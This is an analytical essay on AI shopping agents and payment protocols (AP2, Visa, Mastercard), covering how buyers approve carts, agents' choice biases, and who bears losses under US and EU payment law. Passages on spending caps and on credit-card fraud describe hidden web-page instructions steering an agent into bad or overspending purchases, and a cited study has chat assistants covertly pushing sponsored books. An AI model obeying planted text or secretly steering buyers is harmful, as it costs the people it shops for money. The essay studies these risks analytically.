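The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Visa is piloting a single connection through which agents can use Visa and other cards. In November, Visa announced that it would extend its European preparation program to merchants and payment providers, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). For now, a person probably still confirms a typical consumer purchase through these networks on a phone.

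### Four designs compared

The Mastercard rows below follow the Verifiable Intent draft.

| Design | What the buyer approves | When | On whose screen | Who signs | Limits afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, buyer present | A finished cart and its payment | Just before payment | A trusted surface, run by a wallet, an issuer or the agent's provider, among others | The buyer's wallet or the agent's provider | This cart and this amount |
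| AP2, buyer absent | Conditions for a later purchase | Before the agent has a cart | The same | The wallet or provider signs the conditions; the agent signs the later purchase | The constraints and the expiry time |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A finished order | Just before payment | The agent's app | Nobody has to sign the buyer's acceptance | One merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time |
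| Visa Intelligent Commerce | An instruction with a spending limit, and usually a product | Passkey before or after the choice of product | Passkey in Visa's window; products in the agent's app | The buyer authenticates with a passkey; the agent signs its own requests | One agent, merchant and amount, within the instruction's limit and expiry time |
| Mastercard, buyer present | A final cart and its payment | Just before payment | The buyer's device, in no particular app | The buyer's device | The approved cart and payment, for about 15 minutes |
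| Mastercard, buyer absent | Conditions for a later purchase | Before the agent has a cart | The same | The buyer's device signs the conditions; the agent signs the later purchase | Amount, payee and merchant, for 24 hours to 30 days |

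## What the buyer does not see when approving a cart

Most of these designs leave a record of what the buyer approved. A merchant that later uses this record to defend a sale may want it to support three separate claims:

- Nobody altered the record after the buyer approved it.
- The buyer understood it.
- The buyer would have chosen this product over the alternatives.

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for headphones under $200, sees a pair at $190 on the confirmation screen and approves it with a fingerprint. The signature and the hash can establish only that the buyer approved that pair at that price. AP2 relies on the trusted surface to obtain "informed user consent", but a mandate does not show how well informed the buyer was. Whether the buyer chose this pair over others depends on headphones that were never on the screen and that the agent may never have looked at.

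A buyer can understand every word of the order and still not know that the same shop sells a better pair for $130.

### A $190 product under a $200 cap

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from leading an agent into a bad purchase. The merchant's signature shows only that the offer is genuine, so the designers rely on the constraints in an open mandate to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded".

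An attacker can make the buyer worse off without exceeding the spending limit. The good pair of headphones costs $130 and is worth $220 to this buyer, a gain of $90. The poor pair costs $190 and turns out to be worth $100, a loss of $90. An attacker who steers the agent to the poor pair therefore leaves the buyer $180 worse off than if the agent had bought the good pair. The credential provider still approves the payment because $190 is below the $200 limit.

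If the poor pair is worthless and the shop refuses a refund, the buyer ends up $280 worse off than with the good pair, which is more than the cap. The cap limits how much the buyer spends, but not how much worse the purchase is than the best one available. Buyers also tend to set the cap at the most they would pay, well above what a good product might cost, which leaves room for a bad purchase. Listing acceptable product IDs would lower the possible loss, but only for a buyer who already knows which headphones to list.

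AP2 checks constraints only when a purchase relies on an open mandate, so a buyer who approves a finished cart doesn't have this protection. Only the buyer, looking at the screen, checks the choice of headphones. Independent security analyses by Aviv and colleagues and by Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, also distinguish a sound record from sound inputs.

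### Eight products on a page

An agent can also choose badly even when no one is attacking it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed two rows of four products. They asked agents to pick a good product for a typical person, with no further requirements. In 500 random scenarios for each of eight product categories, they shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

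A conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices, was fitted to the agent's choices. It gives each product a score U based on its features, and the probability that the agent picks product j is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U_k) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the product's odds of being picked by about 2.9. The tag would raise a product's chance from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24%.

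| Model | Favored position | A 10% product tagged "Overall Pick" | A 10% product tagged "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, middle columns | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third and fourth columns | 42.6% | 7.9% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products, but position had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product an estimated five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain data list instead of a web page.

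The newest models in the study almost always followed a stated budget, color or brand, but did less well when the buyer left the criterion open. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A buyer could therefore give the same app the same request a month later and get a different product, with nothing on the confirmation screen to explain why.

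### The first offer to arrive

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

In a test with three identical businesses, the leading models chose each position in the search results about equally often. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Agents took the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

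These results don't necessarily conflict with the strong position effects that Allouah and colleagues found. In the mock shop, the agent chose directly from the page. In the simulated market, search was only an early step, and the bias appeared later, when the agent took an acceptable offer without waiting for others.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare (the value customers received minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. An agent may have accepted the first reply, even though a buyer who sees one restaurant on a confirmation screen may assume it compared dozens.

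Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents should assist people rather than replace them, particularly when the stakes are high. They also found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome when their search results were the three best matches for each request.

### The same hotel search at $247 or $393

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 booking tasks based on 179 real New York hotels, listing the hotels in two orders for each task. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The others weighed price against quality, and the more capable ones did so more consistently, but they differed in how much they would pay for quality. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

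In one task, agents could choose the voco Times Square South at $148, with a guest score of 8.0, or the Kimpton Theta at $281, with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the voco, and Phi-4 Mini chose the Kimpton. A mandate for a Manhattan hotel under $300 with a score of at least 8 would permit either. A buyer who saw only the Kimpton might well approve it without knowing that another agent would have chosen a hotel that cost $133 less.

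Kireyev calculated how much each model would pay for one extra point of guest score when a room costs about $250. The median was $269, while the studies of human travelers that Kireyev reviewed mostly put the value below about $60. The comparison is rough because no people took the same test and the amounts changed with the wording of the prompt. Companies have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4. If the pattern holds, those models will choose more consistently, but a buyer will still have to test each one to learn what it tends to choose.

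Sellers can influence these preferences with a sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) paired near-identical products, added a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the claim is worth. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six kinds of claim won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. The top of that range is about $32 on $150 headphones.

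Some of these claims are informative, since a popular product may be better. But one of the largest premiums came from replacing "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", which states the same fact. The confirmation screen shows the buyer the price but not the wording that led the agent to accept it.

All these experiments measure what agents select. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that this is not the same as measuring how much a buyer benefits; the guest at the Kimpton, for example, may still enjoy the stay.

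### Accepting one pair or choosing among several

A buyer who sees only one product can judge whether it is worth its price, but needs to see others to judge which is worth the most above its price. If a buyer values a $190 pair of headphones at $195, approving it is sensible because the buyer gains $5. If the buyer could also choose a $130 pair they value at $220, they would gain $90, so choosing the $190 pair would be an $85 mistake. A buyer can make this mistake without being deceived or misunderstanding the order, because the confirmation step covers only the pair in the cart.

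If the agent always picks the best product, the buyer loses nothing by approving its pick instead of choosing carefully. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) assumes this in an economic model of three products of different quality. The agent knows what the buyer values, and the buyer approves its pick unless the product is worth less than its price. The shopping experiments give little reason to expect real agents to always pick the best product.

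The same theoretical model also shows how simply handing the choice back to buyers can harm them. In another version, an assistant shows the buyer the two best products, and the buyer compares them but gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. Some buyers who would otherwise have bought the high-quality product see a middling one beside it, focus on the price difference and switch. They end up worse off, even though their best option was on the screen and had become cheaper.

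### Search rankings and shop assistants

People already let others narrow their choices. Few shoppers read past the first page of search results, and many buy whatever a shop assistant recommends. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also favor products near the top of a page and respond to a platform's badges. An agent that prefers the top row may therefore choose no worse than a tired shopper would, and it will keep track of the budget.

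The fair comparison is with real shoppers rather than ideal ones, and real shoppers using a search page can still see the other results. A buyer who takes the first pair of headphones can see that the next pair costs $60 less, and learns something about prices without clicking on it. Similarly, a customer with a pushy shop assistant can still look at the shelf. Outsiders can also examine a public ranking by running the same search, whereas an agent's ranking may exist only inside one conversation.

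*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested related differences with 2,012 people who each picked an eBook to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so about 20% of choices would be sponsored by chance.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
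| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People using search almost never identified the promoted books, even though they could see the ranking. Promotion in search also hardly changed their choices, and simply listing sponsored books first in a chat had no significantly larger effect. Choices shifted much more when the chat argued for particular books, even though buyers could still see others.

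The experiment didn't include an agent that presents a single finished cart. Such an agent wouldn't need to argue for the sponsor's product, because the buyer would get it unless they refused.

### What a confirmation screen could show

A better screen could give buyers some of the missing information, but AP2's two closed mandates have no fields for products the agent rejected, differences from the buyer's request, or money the agent's provider earns from the sale. A wallet could therefore display every field and still leave these out.

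Differences from the request are probably the easiest to add. A buyer might have asked for black over-ear headphones under $200 that are comfortable with glasses:

| Request | Cart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | $190 with shipping | Met |
| Over-ear | Over-ear | Met |
| Black | Dark blue | Different |
| Comfortable with glasses | No product data | Not checked |

The "Not checked" row may be the most useful, because it shows the buyer where to look. The chat app should save the buyer's original message before the language model interprets it. Otherwise, an agent that missed the glasses would also leave them out of the table.

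Rejected alternatives are harder to show fairly, because the agent could choose ones that make its pick look good. The $190 pair looks modestly priced next to a $260 pair. Guo and colleagues recall that sales of Williams-Sonoma's existing bread maker rose after the retailer introduced a larger, more expensive one, although the existing model's price and quality had not changed. A fixed rule would leave the agent less room to do this. The screen could always show the cheapest and the best-rated products that meet the buyer's conditions, and how many products the agent compared. In the hotel example, the $148 voco would then appear beside the $281 Kimpton. The rule would cover only products the agent found, so a short search would still produce a poor comparison, but the buyer could tell from the number of products compared that the search was short.

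A commission gives the agent's provider a reason to prefer one shop. The evidence for labels is discouraging. In the eBook experiment, the warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers explained the persuasion and identified the sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had already seen the labels. Perhaps the labels hadn't made clear what the sponsorship meant. A line such as "this shop pays your assistant $12 if you buy" might work better at the moment of payment, but Salvi and colleagues didn't test one.

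A merchant could include a commission in the signed checkout, where the hash would protect it along with the price. That would give regulators and researchers a reliable record even if most buyers ignored it. The record would not cover a yearly fee for favorable placement, because that fee isn't tied to a particular sale. The agent's provider would have to disclose the fee separately, and if another company ran the wallet, that company couldn't tell whether the disclosure was complete.

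## Who bears the loss from a wrong purchase

Better screens would prevent some bad purchases, but somebody has to pay for the rest, and who pays depends on what went wrong. Take a buyer who wants red running shoes in a wide fit for less than $100:

- The agent puts blue shoes in the cart, and the buyer approves them without noticing the color.
- The buyer signs conditions with a $100 limit and leaves, and the agent pays $130.
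- The agent buys a red pair for $95, which meets every signed condition, but the shoes are too narrow to wear.
- A thief takes over the buyer's account and has the agent send shoes to another address.

### AP2's table of disputes

The 2025 specification of AP2 has a table of six kinds of dispute, with the main evidence for each. Three of the four shoe purchases fit one of its rows:

| Purchase | AP2's name for it | Evidence |
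|---|---|---|
| Blue shoes, approved | Mispick, Approved by User | The signed cart, which shows the wrong item |
| $130 against a $100 limit | Mispick, Unapproved by User | The signed conditions compared with the cart |
| Red but too narrow | None | None |
| Thief's order | Account Takeover | Authentication signals from the session and the signing |

The other three rows cover buyers who falsely claim fraud, merchants that never deliver, and attackers who alter an order in transit.

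The table has no row for the narrow shoes, probably because there would be no evidence to enter. The cart matches the conditions, so the records show a successful purchase. Unless another rule lets the buyer return the shoes, the buyer bears the loss.

AP2 calls the table a helpful guide and "not a binding contract of any kind", because each payment network sets its own liability terms. Version 0.2 leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The 2025 text says responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the issuer, and on an AI agent only if the agent got an important decision wrong. Its example is an account takeover. Software can't pay for a loss, so "the agent" must mean a company behind it, but the text doesn't specify which company or whether picking blue instead of red would count as getting an important decision wrong.

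### How a mandate changes the dispute

If a buyer sets a $100 limit and the agent spends $130, a buyer without a mandate has only the chat history as evidence of the limit. A signed open mandate is much better evidence, and it also shows that the credential provider should have refused the payment. The buyer can then blame both the company whose agent overspent and the credential provider, which skipped its check.

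AP2 version 0.2 lists the checks an investigator must make before using mandates as evidence. The investigator must repeat the merchant's comparison of the cart with the conditions. For the Payment Mandate, the investigator must repeat only the payment processor's check that the payment belongs to this checkout. The list doesn't include comparing the payment with the price limit, which is in the open Payment Mandate, but an investigator who has both documents can easily do this.

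Getting the documents may be harder. The specification names the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate. For the Payment Mandate, it names the agent, the credential provider, the network and the payment processor. It doesn't list the buyer, or the issuer in its role as the bank handling the complaint. AP2 doesn't specify an automated way to request a Checkout Mandate, though its designers note that one would be very useful. It also sets no rule on how long anyone must keep the records.

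The same signature helps the merchant when a buyer disputes the charge for the blue shoes. Under AP2, merchants are expected to submit mandates, as far as each network's rules allow, during representment, the stage at which a merchant contests a chargeback. The merchant can show that it offered the blue shoes, that someone approved them and that it shipped them.

That result seems fair between the buyer and the merchant, since the merchant had no way of knowing about the red ones. It seems less fair between the buyer and the agent's provider, whose software made the mistake. The provider could fix it for every customer at once, while each buyer can only check the screen more carefully. A chargeback can't settle the dispute with the provider because it takes money from the merchant. The buyer would need a separate claim against the provider, based on its terms of service or general liability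 law.

Under existing card network rules, if a buyer passes a 3-D Secure identity check, the issuer usually bears the loss from a later claim that a stranger used the card. This protects merchants against fraud claims, but not against complaints that the goods were wrong. A merchant that wants a new check while the buyer is away also has to bring the buyer back to complete it, which defeats much of the purpose of an open mandate.

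### US debit cards: a friend who buys too much

Regulation E, the main US federal rule for debit card payments, limits a consumer's liability for "unauthorized" transfers. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

An exception applies when the consumer has given the card to someone else. *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, from the US debit network SHAZAM, describes someone who offers to buy a missing dinner ingredient and adds a few things for themselves. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the cardholder is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker oversteps in this way. The cardholder is not liable for transfers made after telling the bank that this person may no longer use the account.

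An AI agent fits this rule badly, because a "person" in Regulation E is a human being or an organization. A lawyer could classify the $130 purchase in at least three ways:

- The agent is a tool, so the buyer initiated the payment. It then can't be unauthorized.
- The agent's provider is a person to whom the buyer gave the card. It overstepped, so the buyer is liable, as with the friend.
- The provider is a person, but the buyer never gave it the card. It received a scoped token from the card network, so the exception doesn't apply, and it had no authority to pay $130.

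Only the last reading gives the buyer a refund, and a signed mandate supports it by showing where the agent's authority ended. But under Regulation E, an "access device" can be a card or any "other means of access" to an account, which could well include a token the buyer arranged for the agent. Keeping the shoes may also weaken the buyer's claim, because the buyer has then received a benefit. A federal appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents in an August 2026 opinion quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

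The buyer's right to notify the bank may matter more for agents than for friends, because AP2 has no procedure for canceling an open mandate early. If the agent's provider counts as a person with the buyer's card, the buyer can change who bears the loss from later transfers by telling the bank that the provider is no longer authorized to make them.

The thief's order is the easiest case, because a payment by someone who obtained the access device through fraud is unauthorized. How much the buyer can lose depends on how quickly they report it. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that a debit card is gone. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The consumer can owe $500, which is $50 of the first payment and $450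 of the second. Calling by Wednesday would have kept the loss to $50.

Benton adds that a bank can't increase these amounts even if the consumer was negligent, for instance by writing the PIN on the card. Card networks typically promise to reduce them to zero, with some exceptions. A buyer who is careless with a password can therefore get most or all of the money back after a theft, but one who carelessly approves blue shoes has authorized the payment and gets nothing back under these rules.

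### US credit cards: wrong goods and apparent authority

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which gives the buyer more protection when goods are wrong and a different test of authority.

| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that makes a payment valid | Actual | Actual, implied or apparent |
| A person given the card overspends | The buyer pays, until they notify the bank | The same |
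| A thief uses a stolen card | $50, $500 or more, depending on when the buyer reports it | At most $50 |
| A thief uses only the card number online | No liability if the buyer reports it within 60 days of the statement | No liability |
| The merchant delivers the wrong goods | Not covered as an error | A billing error, which the issuer must investigate |

Apparent authority generally means that the cardholder's own conduct gave others good reason to believe that someone was allowed to buy for them. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* leaves the details to state law. A mandate could weaken a merchant's claim that it relied on apparent authority. A merchant that has read "one red pair" can hardly say it thought the agent was allowed to buy three blue ones. But the merchant normally doesn't see the price limit, so it could honestly believe that the agent was allowed to spend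 $130. The credential provider could not, because it sees the limit.

Hidden instructions on a web page may also lead to different results for debit and credit cards. Regulation E's comment on fraud, which applies to debit cards, concerns a person who obtained the access device from the consumer. An attacker who plants text that makes the agent overspend may never have obtained the device. The corresponding comment for credit cards also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which describes the attack better. If the buyer could find out that the seller planted the text, the seller would be an obvious target for a fraud claim.

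Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a credit card holder can also dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver "as agreed", such as when the merchant sends a different product or the wrong quantity, or delivers to the wrong place. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send a written notice and doesn't have to contact the merchant first. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter.

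The standard is what the merchant agreed to deliver, not what the buyer told the agent. If the signed cart lists red shoes and a blue pair arrives, the mandate is excellent evidence for the buyer. But if the cart lists blue shoes, delivering a blue pair is not an error, even if the chat history shows that the buyer asked for red. The narrow shoes don't qualify as a delivery error either, because they are the shoes in the order, and the rule excludes disputes about the quality of goods that the buyer accepted.

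### Contracts made by software in the United States

These card rules don't settle whether the buyer has a binding contract with the shop. Every state except New York has adopted a 1999 model law that covers this question, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without review by an individual. A shopping agent that buys overnight fits this definition. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions, so the buyer's absence doesn't by itself undo the sale.

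Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent avoid the result if that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. An example is typing 11 pairs instead of 1 on a website with no review page.

Agent purchases mostly fall outside this rule. With the blue shoes, the agent made the error, and the confirmation screen gave the buyer a chance to correct it. Errors in the buyer's conditions are a little harder to classify. A buyer who types a limit of $1,000 instead of $100 has made a personal error, but perhaps only in dealing with their own agent, and section 10 doesn't cover such dealings. If the agent is treated as the provider's agent instead, the buyer might have a claim against the provider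 and still owe the shop. AP2's trusted surface also displays the conditions before the buyer signs, which seems to give the buyer a chance to correct them. The general law of mistake still applies, but it usually gives the buyer little help against a seller that had no reason to suspect an error.

### EU payments: consent and an exact amount

Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their payment provider. The payer can consent to a series of payments and can give that consent through the merchant. A signed set of conditions could therefore count as consent if the provider's terms recognize it.

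A €130 payment against a €100 limit would then lack consent. Article 73 requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the payer. PSD2 has no direct counterpart to the American comment about the overspending co-worker, so this buyer is probably better off in the EU than in the United States. The bank could still argue that the buyer had been grossly negligent with the card details. But under Article 72, the bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent or gross negligence.

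Consent is separate from strong customer authentication, the EU's rule for checking who is paying. The buyer must pass two independent checks, drawn from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, Article 97 also requires the authentication to be linked to a specific amount and payee. Under the technical rules in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the buyer must be made aware of both, and a change to either invalidates the approval.

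A closed Payment Mandate fits this rule well because it specifies one amount and one payee. An open mandate, such as "up to €100 at any of these five shops", doesn't fit because the exact amount and payee are set only when the agent signs later, and that signature isn't a check of the buyer's identity.

The rules exempt only some of the purchases an agent might make. The buyer's bank can skip the check for payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. It can also skip the check for merchants the buyer has listed as trusted, and for some larger payments that it or the merchant's bank rates as low-risk. A €95 purchase from whichever shop first drops its price may be exempt only if one of the two banks rates it as low-risk.

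The purchase could also be treated as a payment the merchant initiates, like a gym fee. The European Banking Authority accepts that such payments need no new check if the buyer passed one when setting up the arrangement. But a shopping agent acts for the buyer, so it isn't obvious that the merchant initiates the payment. If it does, Article 76 lets the buyer reclaim a payment whose exact amount they hadn't approved, provided it was more than they could reasonably have expected. They must ask within eight weeks. A buyer who signed a €100 maximum would struggle to argue that €95 was more than they could reasonably have expected.

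Under Article 74, the buyer generally bears no loss from an unauthorized payment if their bank didn't require strong authentication. European banks therefore have a financial reason to bring an absent buyer back to authenticate, even when the agent holds a valid open mandate.

On 27 November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a Payment Services Regulation, which is to replace much of PSD2. The regulation strengthens refunds for customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. That would help some victims of theft, but not a customer whose genuine agent bought narrow shoes while staying within its conditions. PSD2 continues to apply until the new rules take effect.

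### Who presses the EU order button?

Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive separately requires the merchant to show the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the consumer orders. The merchant must also ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders with a button, it must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the merchant doesn't comply, the consumer isn't bound by the order.

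Agent checkouts expose merchants to this strong remedy because another company may have written the button a buyer uses to approve a finished cart in a chat app or wallet. In the 2022 case *Fuhrmann-2*, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the ordering process. A merchant could therefore lose an otherwise valid sale because a wallet's button read only "Confirm".

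When the buyer signs only the conditions for a purchase, the merchant has no cart to show them, and software places the order later. One can argue that the agent represents the buyer, who is bound as if they had sent a friend to the shop. The counterargument is that the rule on button labels exists to make a person aware of the cost, and a correctly labeled button doesn't do that when software places the order.

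In the 2024 case *Conny*, a tenant had ordered a service online and would owe a fee only if the company recovered money from the landlord. The court held that the order button still had to state the obligation to pay. An open mandate is similar because the buyer agrees now to a payment that depends on a later event. The same reasoning suggests that the screen where the buyer signs the conditions should also state the obligation to pay. But the case involved a trader's own website and a known service, so a court could decide differently when the product has not yet been chosen.

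### Fourteen days to return the narrow shoes

Under Articles 9 to 16 of the directive, EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. The merchant must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the buyer usually pays for the return.

This helps the buyer in the one case AP2's table omits. The buyer of the narrow shoes doesn't have to show that the agent broke a condition or that the merchant was at fault. It also doesn't matter whether the buyer approved the cart, signed conditions or never looked at the screen. If returning the shoes costs €8, the loss falls from €95 to €8. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required merchants that sell through an online interface to provide a withdrawal function there, so that leaving a contract is about as easy as entering it.

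US federal law has no comparable general right for online purchases, so an American buyer depends on the shop's return policy. An agent could check that policy before buying, but AP2 version 0.2 has no constraint that would require a refundable product.

The EU right has exceptions, including custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and leisure services on a set date. Concert tickets generally fall under the leisure exception, so a buyer who wanted seats close to the stage and got a pair behind a pillar for €990 can't simply return them. Ticket buyers have the weakest protection even though an open mandate expresses their wishes least well and leaves the agent the most to guess.

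### Permission to buy and permission to enter the shop

A mandate records the buyer's permission. Amazon and Perplexity are fighting in court over a separate question, whether the shop must let the agent in. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), a district court granted Amazon an injunction against the assistant in March 2026 under federal and California computer-crime laws, but stays kept the order from taking effect.

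The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, attributes the ruling to the technical setup. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the computer-crime laws. An agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers might not get the same result.

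MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 10 September, the appeals court left its decision in place. The case continues in the district court.

The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". If another court applied the same idea to Regulation E, the buyer would have initiated the $130 payment and could not claim that it was unauthorized. But according to McCarthy, the judges limited their opinion to computer access and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. A buyer might therefore bring such a claim against an agent's provider over a wrong purchase.

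The ruling also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks what this means for Perplexity's users, who have accepted those terms and might face claims themselves. Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a message that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

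## When confirmation becomes rubber-stamping

A buyer who asks an agent for red shoes but approves blue ones has usually authorized the payment, and often has to keep the shoes or pay to return them. Holding buyers to their approval is reasonable if most people would notice the wrong color, but if few would, the confirmation step mainly makes buyers pay for the agent's mistakes.

### Two buyers who approve almost everything

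Rubber-stamping means approving so routinely that a wrong purchase gets through as easily as a right one. The best measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong purchases shown to buyers that they notice and refuse. Companies can count approvals much more easily, but the approval rate is a poor substitute because a high rate may only mean that nearly all the purchases were right.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent prepares 300 purchases a year and gets 2% of them (six) wrong. One buyer detects 90% of the wrong carts and another detects 20%. Neither rejects a correct cart.

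| | Attentive buyer | Inattentive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong carts refused per year, on average | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Wrong carts approved per year, on average | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Share of all carts approved | 98.2% | 99.6% |

The inattentive buyer pays for eight times as many wrong purchases, but the two approval rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

More generally, let e be the share of carts that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct carts that the buyer refuses. The approval rate is then 1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f. When e is 2% and f is zero, the approval rate stays between 98% and 100% however carefully the buyer looks. If the inattentive buyer also refuses about four correct carts a year, perhaps after changing their mind, their approval rate drops to 98.2%, the same as the attentive buyer's.

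When rubber-stamping is complete, the buyer refuses wrong carts (d) at the same rate as right ones (f). Approving without much checking can still be sensible, since six wrong purchases may be less of a burden than 300 careful reviews. But an approval given for that reason is evidence that the buyer trusts the agent, not that they examined the cart.

The detection rate also depends on what the confirmation screen shows. Buyers can't spot a wrong color if the screen doesn't show the color, so a fair test of the buyer uses only errors that are visible on the screen.

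The 2% error rate is an assumption, and some agents do far worse. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), shopping assistants built on freely downloadable models produced exactly the right cart in only 30% to 57% of trials. Some found everything the customer wanted but also added unwanted items. With an agent that unreliable, a high approval rate would show that buyers were missing errors. A buyer who approved 99% of carts when 43% were wrong could have caught at most 2.3% of the wrong carts.

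### Repeated warnings

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people approve things they should refuse. The best studied is habituation, in which a person responds less to something the more often they see it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

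Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to the warnings declined and only partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment that showed people privacy warnings while they installed apps on their own phones. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed.

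In an earlier experiment that more closely resembles a confirmation screen, summarized by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third of its previous level. Someone confirming a weekly grocery order in its usual layout could similarly miss one wrong item.

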